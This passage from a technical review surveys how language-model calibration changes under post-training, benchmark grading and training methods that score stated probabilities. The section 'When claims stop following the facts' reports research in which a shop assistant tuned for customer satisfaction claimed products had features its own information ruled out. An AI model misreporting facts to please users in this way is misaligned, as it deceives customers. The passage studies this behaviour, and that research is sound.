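Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. As *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out, it solves the formula for the reward and fits the language model to the raters' choices, again by log loss. The loss is proper for predicting those choices, but it uses the probabilities of the answers only to predict which one raters will choose. If the data hold a single choice for each pair of answers, the loss keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly over the other. Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) that this pushes models towards certainty in answers for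 which they have little basis.

### Rewarding only correct answers

This would happen even with perfect raters. Suppose every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0, and a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions it can't tell apart. Its likelier answer averages 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, a difference of 0.4. With $\beta=0.2$, this difference is again twice the penalty strength, so the probability of the likelier answer rises from 70% to 94.5%.

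For questions with two possible answers, this reward has the following effect:

| Confidence before | Reward advantage divided by β | Confidence after | Confidence after, at temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 2 | 94.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 4 | 99.8% | 87% |

A program divides a model's logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In this example, a single temperature almost restores the original confidence because the reward exaggerated existing differences.

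Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they ran a quick experiment on an assistant they had trained with RLHF from their own base models. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

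For example, suppose an answer earns a style bonus of twice the penalty strength, whatever the model's confidence in it. Under the formula, an answer with a 50% probability rises to 88%, and a temperature of 2.5 lowers it only to 69%. Wording may be distorted in the same way, since *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the highest temperatures available.

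### Token probabilities before and after

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074.

Commercial developers seldom release the base versions of their models, so later comparisons mostly use open models. Nakkiran and colleagues included post-trained models in their 650 evaluations and found that many were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. But when post-trained models reasoned step by step through school mathematics, they were underconfident, like the base models.

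Their most informative comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only where training uses log loss on the answers themselves. The comparison covers only one family of models, though *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found marked overconfidence after DPO in a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

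Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and read the models' probabilities for the four letters:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat template | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned without template | Calibration error, tuned with template |
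|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, and the template accounted for only 0.027 of that. The smaller Gemma model was wrong 42% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.42, about what it would have if it were certain of every letter it chose.

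Huang and colleagues studied the most harmful errors, those a model makes with high confidence. They asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and the tuned models 560 to 2,061. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error was 0.018 in the base version and 0.262 in the tuned version. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects.

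Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which makes long answers look more confident. If a ten-token sentence has nine predictable tokens and one decisive token with a probability of 60%, its average is 95%. Tuned models that reply in sentences would pass the threshold more easily than base models that reply in a word. The tuned models also scored 8 to 11 points lower on accuracy, the reverse of the MMLU result. Huang and colleagues marked answers by matching strings, so differences in format may also have contributed to the accuracy gap.

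A further test with the base models' own prompts reduces this problem. The table gives the number of confident errors in each condition:

| Model | Base | Tuned, with the base model's prompt | Tuned, with chat template | Share of the increase that remains without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

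Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in one model and most of it in the other two, so the counts from Huang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the increase. Tuning did multiply confident errors by a factor of 4 to 14 with the prompt held constant. The template probably matters less on MMLU because every answer there is a single letter.

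### Stated probabilities before and after

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting a confidence from RLHF-trained assistants. One was to sample ten answers and take the share that agreed with the most common one. The other was to ask for an answer and a probability in the same reply. The table gives calibration errors for trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The measure squares each gap, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.

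| Assistant | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

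Stated probabilities were better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often helped further, cutting GPT-4's error on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. Reasoning step by step before stating a probability did not help. Errors on TruthfulQA stayed high under both methods, as one would expect if models state more confidence in misconceptions that more people believe.

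Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated probabilities were much less well calibrated after tuning. Averaged over their six models, the calibration error of stated percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. This doesn't contradict the finding of Tian and colleagues, who compared two measures of confidence in the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same measure before and after tuning. Stated probabilities can become less well calibrated during post-training and still be better calibrated than the share of agreeing samples.

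The tests also differ in who chooses the answers. Tian and colleagues let each assistant choose its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues wrote each of the four options into the conversation as though the model had given it, then asked the model how confident it was. Only 25% of those answers are correct, so a model that replied "90%" every time would have a calibration error of 0.65.

Attributing the same option to the user instead lowered the models' stated percentages by 18 points on average and improved calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference an "ownership bias". With so many false options, though, anything that lowers confidence in all of them improves calibration, so the improvement doesn't show that the models became better at telling true options from false ones.

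### When claims stop following the facts

In these tests the model has to recall a fact, but Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, put the fact in the prompt and measured whether the model reported it. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth.

An assistant helps a customer choose among three products in an online shop. The customer wants a particular feature. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product may indicate that it has the feature, that it lacks it, or nothing either way. Liang and colleagues built 3,600 scenarios, a third for each condition, and had another language model classify what the assistant claimed. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate customer satisfaction:

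| What the assistant's information indicates | Claims the feature, before | Claims the feature, after | Claims it is missing, before | Claims it is missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

In the remaining cases the assistant expressed uncertainty. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after RLHF. In the units of log loss, the assistant's claim carried 0.33 nats of information about the condition before RLHF and 0.08 nats afterwards. When the assistant told a customer that the product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. A claim made at random would have been supported 33% of the time. Meanwhile, the share of replies with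 the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probability of the first token as a measure of belief. These beliefs changed less than the claims did. After RLHF, the models often asserted that a product had the feature even when the measured belief was low. An index of how little the claims depended on the beliefs, also on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model has become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it has become confused about it.

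RLHF may not have as large an effect elsewhere, because these were small models rewarded for pleasing customers who couldn't check the claims. In the same group's broader test of 2,400 scenarios, four kinds of misleading language each became only 8 to 10 points more common. The experiment does show that a model can stop reporting a fact that is still in its prompt.

### Whether the knowledge survives

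MMLU accuracy rose in all six models after RLHF, which is evidence against a general loss of facts as the explanation for poor calibration after RLHF. A model could still lose information about which of its answers are doubtful. The best evidence for this comes from Huang and colleagues, who tried to tell right answers from wrong ones by how much ten sampled answers varied in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

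But their sampling would have hidden much of the difference that remained. They used a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences, and kept only the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. With two possible one-token answers, any answer that starts above about 82% is then chosen every time, so a doubtful answer at 85% would look the same as a safe one at 99.9%. Kadavath and colleagues' success with a single temperature is evidence that the difference can survive training, because changing the temperature can't restore a ranking that training has erased.

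A second explanation is that the model keeps the information but no longer reports it. The shop experiment supports this, and so does *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper identified a direction in base models' internal activity that corresponds to stated confidence. Shifting tuned models along this direction changed their stated confidence accordingly in all three families tested, so post-training had not removed the mechanism. But this doesn't show that, without the shift, a tuned model's position along the direction still separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

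Huang and colleagues looked for signs of suppressed uncertainty by extracting a prediction at each layer of Mistral-7B. In confident errors, the wrong answer had almost no lead until the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew sharply. Confident correct answers showed nearly the same pattern, so the late rise is not evidence that the model represented uncertainty and then suppressed it.

The third explanation, from Wagner and Abend, is that a tuned model's token probabilities describe a choice of answer and were never meant to express confidence. The optimum partly supports this. A reward for correct answers shifts probability towards the most likely one, and as the penalty shrinks, a 60% answer and a 90% answer both approach a probability of 100%. The model may be as well informed as before, and the mistake is to read 94.5% as a degree of belief.

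This account best explains the results on token probabilities, and it is compatible with the second. It can't explain the shop assistant, which claimed features that its information ruled out, or the decline in stated percentages, where the model is supposed to report its confidence and not its best guess. The evidence therefore favours a mixture in which token probabilities come to reflect the model's choice of answer, much of the underlying information probably survives, and some training also rewards reports that don't reflect that information. A direct test would take questions on which the base model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and check whether any measure from the tuned model does too.

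### Grading that rewards guessing

A model could still admit uncertainty in words, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p > 0$.

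Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions and has a 40% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those, it scores 80%. If it guesses, it scores 88% and gives 120 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored abstentions the same as wrong answers. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

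When the same grading is the reward in training and the penalty strength is 0.2, an average reward of 0.4 for guessing multiplies the odds of a guess by $e^2$. A model that had abstained on half of its doubtful questions would then abstain on 12% of them.

The argument identifies the best strategy under a given grading scheme. It doesn't show how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, and raters may penalise hedging for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Benchmarks also influence training indirectly, when developers use them to decide which version of a model to keep. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training optimises what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration.

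Kalai and colleagues propose that each question announce a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right loses five points on average and the model does better to abstain. This scoring rewards a model for knowing which side of the threshold it is on. It gives a model at 91% and a model at 99% the same reason to answer, so unlike a strictly proper rule, it doesn't reward either of them for getting the probability itself right.

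## Model probabilities compared with frequencies in the world

Most of the calibration results so far depend on an answer key, and whoever compiled the key is also a writer. Some tests instead compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who earn a certain income, the odds of a die, the result of an experiment or an event that happened after training ended. Writers may still have published the frequency, or a good forecast of the event, so the interpretation of these tests depends on how much of the answer the training text could have supplied.

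### Incomes in the US census

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used 160,000 records from the 2018 American Community Survey. They turned each record into a description of a person, with ten facts such as age, sex, race and place of birth, and asked language models whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some people who share a description earn more than that and others don't, so the right answer is the proportion who do.

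They read off each model's probability in two ways. One version of the question offered options A and B, and the researchers took the probability of the letter for "above $50,000" as a share of the two letters' total, averaged over both orders of the options. The other version asked for a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the calibration error against the recorded incomes for eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions:

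| Model | Letters, base | Letters, tuned | Stated number, base | Stated number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
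| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With letters, the base models gave nearly everyone a probability close to 50%, while the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points on average, and the tuned version was overconfident by 22. The tuned models' scores remained widely spread even when the description contained only race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income. Average calibration error was higher for the tuned models, but the two Gemma models account for most of the increase. Without them, the average rises only from 0.21 to 0.23.

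Cruz and colleagues also conclude that tuning improves stated probabilities. The income results don't support this, since tuning improved them in four pairs of base and tuned models and made them worse in the other four. But for seven of the eight tuned models, the stated number was better calibrated than the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. For GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, the calibration error was 0.24 with the letters and 0.05 with the stated number.

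The models were much better at ranking people. Given a random pair of people, one earning over $50,000 and one not, the larger models gave the higher earner the higher probability about 85% of the time, with or without tuning. A logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million census records did so 79% of the time, and a stronger statistical method 90%. Calibration error can hide how well a model ranks people. About 37% of the people in the data earned over $50,000, so a model that answered 50% for everyone would have an error of 0.13 without ranking them at all. When the models answered with letters, the base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest error, 0.14, and the worst ranking, 62%.

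The models could have learned much of the ranking from what people write, because published statistics and many articles describe who earns more. They could also have learned the level this way, because the prompt introduces each description as data about a survey respondent, and someone copying out such a record would give the recorded income. The text being predicted is therefore close to a faithful report, and a perfect predictor of faithful reports would also be calibrated about incomes. Poor prediction thus explains the base models' caution better than log loss does.

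### Rates in the population

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models reproduce such rates, using ten US datasets on subjects including diabetes, home ownership and arrests. A typical question was "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They either read the probabilities the model assigned to the lettered answers or asked the model to choose the probability from bands five percentage points wide.

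A score of 100 means the model's answers were as close to the survey as sampling error allows. Zero means they were no closer than answers that use no knowledge, such as 50% for everyone. Among openly available models, the best averaged 22 with letters when the question gave one characteristic of the person and 17 when it gave two to five. Asking for the probability raised these scores to 41 and 33.

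The letters are a doubtful measure of what a model knows here, because "no" is the best guess about a single 16-year-old whether 10% or 40% of that age group have used the drug. The scores for stated probabilities are harder to dismiss. On 63 of the harder tasks, a baseline that gave the true overall rate for every group scored 46. If scores were measured against that baseline, every model would score close to zero, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models.

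Plečko and colleagues take this as evidence that models lack robust knowledge of real populations. The models may still be able to tell groups apart. Suppose the true rates in three groups of equal size are 10%, 20% and 30%, and a model answers 20%, 30% and 40%. Each answer is off by 10 percentage points. Answering 20% for every group is off by only 6.7 points on average, so it scores better, even though the model's answers match the differences between groups exactly. The census results suggest that errors of this kind are common.

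Models did best on four datasets, three of which have detailed tables on government websites, so writers had published those answers almost word for word. But access to text isn't enough, since GPT-4.1 still scored zero with web search on 11 tasks where it had scored zero without it.

Plečko and colleagues also put the right frequencies into training text. They had a model write 2,500 short stories from each of two surveys, with each story about one respondent, and fine-tuned two small models on the stories with log loss. On survey questions with lettered answers, scores improved on some tasks and fell on others. On questions that gave several characteristics and asked for a probability, neither model improved on any task. Log loss rewards the right frequency where it appears in the text, but these models didn't carry it over to a question in another format.

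*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models predicted a population's answers more accurately when asked for the whole distribution than when sampled repeatedly to simulate one person at a time. Models specialised in human behaviour showed the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for the distribution.

### Coins, dice and cards

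Games of chance need no survey, because the odds follow from the rules. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Roll a six-sided die" and recorded the probability of each reply's tokens. They then repeated the prompts with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. These are some of the averages for GPT-4.1, over five replies to each version:

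| Prompt | True probability of each outcome | Probability of the reply | Probability of the reply, with the odds specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Roll a die | 16.7% | 96% | 92.4% |
| Pick a playing card | 1.9% | 40% | 13% |
| Pick a month and day | 0.27% | 36% | 2.8% |

Both models always answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die. A forecast that puts 92.4% on "4" and spreads the rest evenly has an expected log loss of 3.50 nats for a fair die, compared with 1.79 for equal probabilities. Specifying the odds sometimes made the probabilities less accurate. For example, the DeepSeek model's average probability for the card it picked rose from 60% to 99.4%.

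Lack of information can't explain these results, since any probability textbook gives the odds for a die. But the prompts ask for one outcome, and the models' probabilities describe which outcome they will name. Both models were post-trained, so the experiment can't show what post-training changed. The base models in the earlier coin experiments also favoured heads, but much less strongly.

### Results of neuroscience experiments

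*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists changed the findings of 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, for example from "increases" to "decreases", but left the background and methods alone. A model's choice was whichever version had the lower perplexity, meaning the lower average log loss per token, which is the quantity that pretraining optimises.

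Fifteen models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, while 171 human experts chose it 63.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about the item reached 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and further next-token training on neuroscience papers raised one model's accuracy by 3 percentage points.

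Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test items excluded, also beat the experts. Accuracy fell sharply when models were given only the sentences with the altered findings, so they were using the background and methods. The training text contained thousands of related results, but probably not the ones being tested.

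The test is still easier than forecasting an experiment. Authors write the background of an abstract after they know the findings, and may frame it to suit those findings. The experts read the same background, so this doesn't explain the models' lead. The answer counted as correct is also the published result, which may not replicate. A model that had learned which results neuroscientists tend to report would do well whether or not those results were true.

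Luo and colleagues call the models calibrated because accuracy rose with the difference in perplexity between the two versions of an abstract. That shows only that the models chose more accurately when the difference was larger. The perplexities could be converted into a probability by treating the two versions as the only possibilities. If both versions are 300 tokens long, and the real one has a perplexity of 8.0 and the altered one 8.1, the real one is about 41 times as probable, which amounts to 98% confidence. BrainBench doesn't test whether such choices are right 98% of the time.

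### Forecasts of future events

Forecasts should be the cleanest test of whether a model tracks the world, because no writer can report an event before it happens. But researchers seldom want to wait for outcomes, so they often ask models about events that have already happened but took place after the training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak.

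The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows the researcher is scoring the question in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had this flaw. Questions generated from later news articles have a related flaw, because news covers what happened more than what didn't.

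Search engines can also leak information from after a cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about American presidential elections, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt gave its cutoff as November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues don't establish how much such leaks inflated earlier results.

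Live contests avoid most of these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In the summer 2026 round of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

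Results on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute gives the same caveat.

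The best systems search for news and combine several models' forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. The success of the best systems shows that language models can be part of an excellent forecaster, but not that next-token prediction alone produces one, especially since some developers also train models on forecast outcomes.

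Human writers also supply part of the answer, because half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms and the prompt can include the crowd's current probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, measured how much this helps. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the crowd's probability and 68.1 with it. Copying that probability unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the crowd, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters and the top AI system came closest.

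Epoch AI points out that if an outcome isn't yet known, it can't have contaminated a model's training data. But the model can still give an accurate probability for it by repeating what a well-informed crowd says.

### Base and post-trained models

Base models' probabilities are most informative about the world when compared with each other, for example to judge which person earns more or which finding is real. Their absolute values are less reliable. They are too close to 50% on census questions and favor heads on coin flips.

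Post-training improved results on some comparisons and worsened them on others. On the income task, it raised the eight models' average ranking accuracy from 80% to 84%, with most of the gain in the smaller models. On the population benchmark, tuned models in every family matched or beat their base versions on average, though they did worse on some individual tasks. On BrainBench, the base models scored about 2 to 4 points higher than the tuned ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that training for conversation hinders scientific inference. A less worrying possibility is that it makes a model worse at predicting journal prose without reducing its neuroscience knowledge.

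The harm from tuning is clearer when one reads a model's token probabilities as frequencies. Asking the model to state a number usually reduces this harm in part. But Cruz and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model varied across census tasks, so a user still needs some recorded outcomes to decide which model's numbers to trust.

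## Training methods that score claims about the world

Developers can use recorded outcomes to train a model as well as to test it. Pretraining scores predictions of a writer's next token. To get probabilities about the world, a developer can have the model state a probability and score it against whether the answer was correct or the event happened. Another approach, called Scientist AI, also uses text, but treats it as evidence of what people said and trains a model to estimate whether what they said is true.

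### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model answers a question and states a probability $q$ that its answer is correct. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let the reward be $-(q-c)^2$, a form of Brier's penalty. If answers of this kind are correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero at $q=p$ and negative everywhere else. "Answers of this kind" are those the model can't tell apart, so it can also raise its expected reward by learning to distinguish them. If a group of answers is 70% correct and the model learns to split it into halves that are 90% and 50% correct, its best expected reward rises from −0.21 to −0.17.

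The same score can apply to an event. The bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, although most writers who state its chance of heads say it is 50%. Scored against real tosses, a report of 60% averages −0.24 and a report of 50% averages −0.25, so training favours the true figure. The advantage is small compared with how much the score varies from toss to toss, so it takes nearly 400 tosses for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

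A model trained on this reward alone could score perfectly by answering that the capital of Australia is Paris and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), therefore add a point for a correct answer:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

With an honest $q$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. One point is the smallest bonus that guarantees this. With a bonus of $b$ points, the expected reward is $bp-p(1-p)$. If $b$ is less than 1, this falls at first as $p$ rises from zero, so a model whose best answer was unlikely enough to be correct would do better with an answer it knew to be wrong.

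The logarithmic score is also proper but works badly here. With a bonus of one point for a correct answer, an honest model's expected reward is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being correct and zero for an answer that is certainly wrong, so the wrong answer earns more. A larger bonus makes this problem rarer but can't remove it, because the slope of the expression falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

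Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model with questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model's calibration error was 0.37. When the reward also included the Brier term, the error was 0.03, with almost the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration if the reward scores it.

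An earlier method scored whole passages. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A second model, standing in for a human reader, used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was a proper score of those probabilities, so paragraphs that led to better forecasts received higher rewards. This method suits long answers, in which no single claim is the answer, but the result depends on how well the simulated reader represents a real one.

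### Where the outcomes come from

The model can't supply $c$ itself. *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as a special case because it needs an external source of truth. The reward it proposes compares a stated confidence with the model's accuracy over repeated answers to the same question. A model that answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time should state 70% confidence. That number measures the model's reliability on the question but doesn't indicate which city is the capital.

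In most of these experiments the external source is a written answer key, so "correct" means matching what the key's author wrote. Suppose 5% of a key's entries are wrong and nothing predicts which. A model that always knew the truth would score highest by stating 95% confidence. If the wrong entries repeat a common misconception, the model can predict them and scores higher by answering with the misconception, like the reporter in the vault example that simulated its labellers.

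Training on resolved forecasts depends less on an answer key, because no one could write down beforehand the answer to a question such as whether a central bank will cut rates by June. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions whose outcomes were known. The model matched or beat OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, in accuracy and was much better calibrated. In a simulation, bets based on its forecasts returned over 10%.

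Prediction markets don't supply enough questions for large-scale training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues automatically generated questions from news reports and trained a model on them with a reward that combined accuracy with a Brier score. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models at predicting events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

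News reports favour events that happened, which can distort this training as well as tests of forecasting. A model rewarded on questions drawn from the news may learn that the events it is asked about usually happen. It would then be calibrated on such questions but too confident that the plans and rumours users ask about will come true.

### What a trained confidence tracks

A model could earn a high reward by learning to recognise its own mistakes or by learning a cruder signal that usually accompanies them. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The loss was the squared error of that prediction. A linear formula computed the prediction from the model's internal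 activity, so the model never wrote a number.

The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with whole topics held back for testing. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation between the predictions and accuracy was 0.73, though some of the gain may come from Yax and colleagues measuring confidence differently.

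They then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. If a question has $M$ options and the model gives them probabilities with entropy $H$, its consistency is

$$1-\frac{H}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always picks the same option. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives 97% to Sydney and 1% each to Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy, measured as the probability on the correct option, is 0.01.

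On medical questions from new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. On arithmetic, the correlation was higher for accuracy (0.99) than for consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

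Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-back arithmetic problems fell between easier and harder ones in the training set, whereas philosophy and ophthalmology were new subjects. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

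This result doesn't mean that the scoring rule failed. A squared error rewards the best prediction available from what the model can distinguish. Suppose a model knows only its own answer probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and these are calibrated. Option $i$ is then correct with probability $p_i$, and in that case the accuracy to be predicted is also $p_i$, so the best prediction is

$$\sum_i p_i\times p_i=\sum_i p_i^2.$$

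Like consistency, this measures how concentrated the answer probabilities are, and with four options it can't fall below 25%. For the model that favours Sydney it is 94%. A model can do better only if something besides its answer probabilities signals that the answer is doubtful. On questions close to its training data, it can learn which kinds it tends to get wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that many errors may have no such signal, because a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones.

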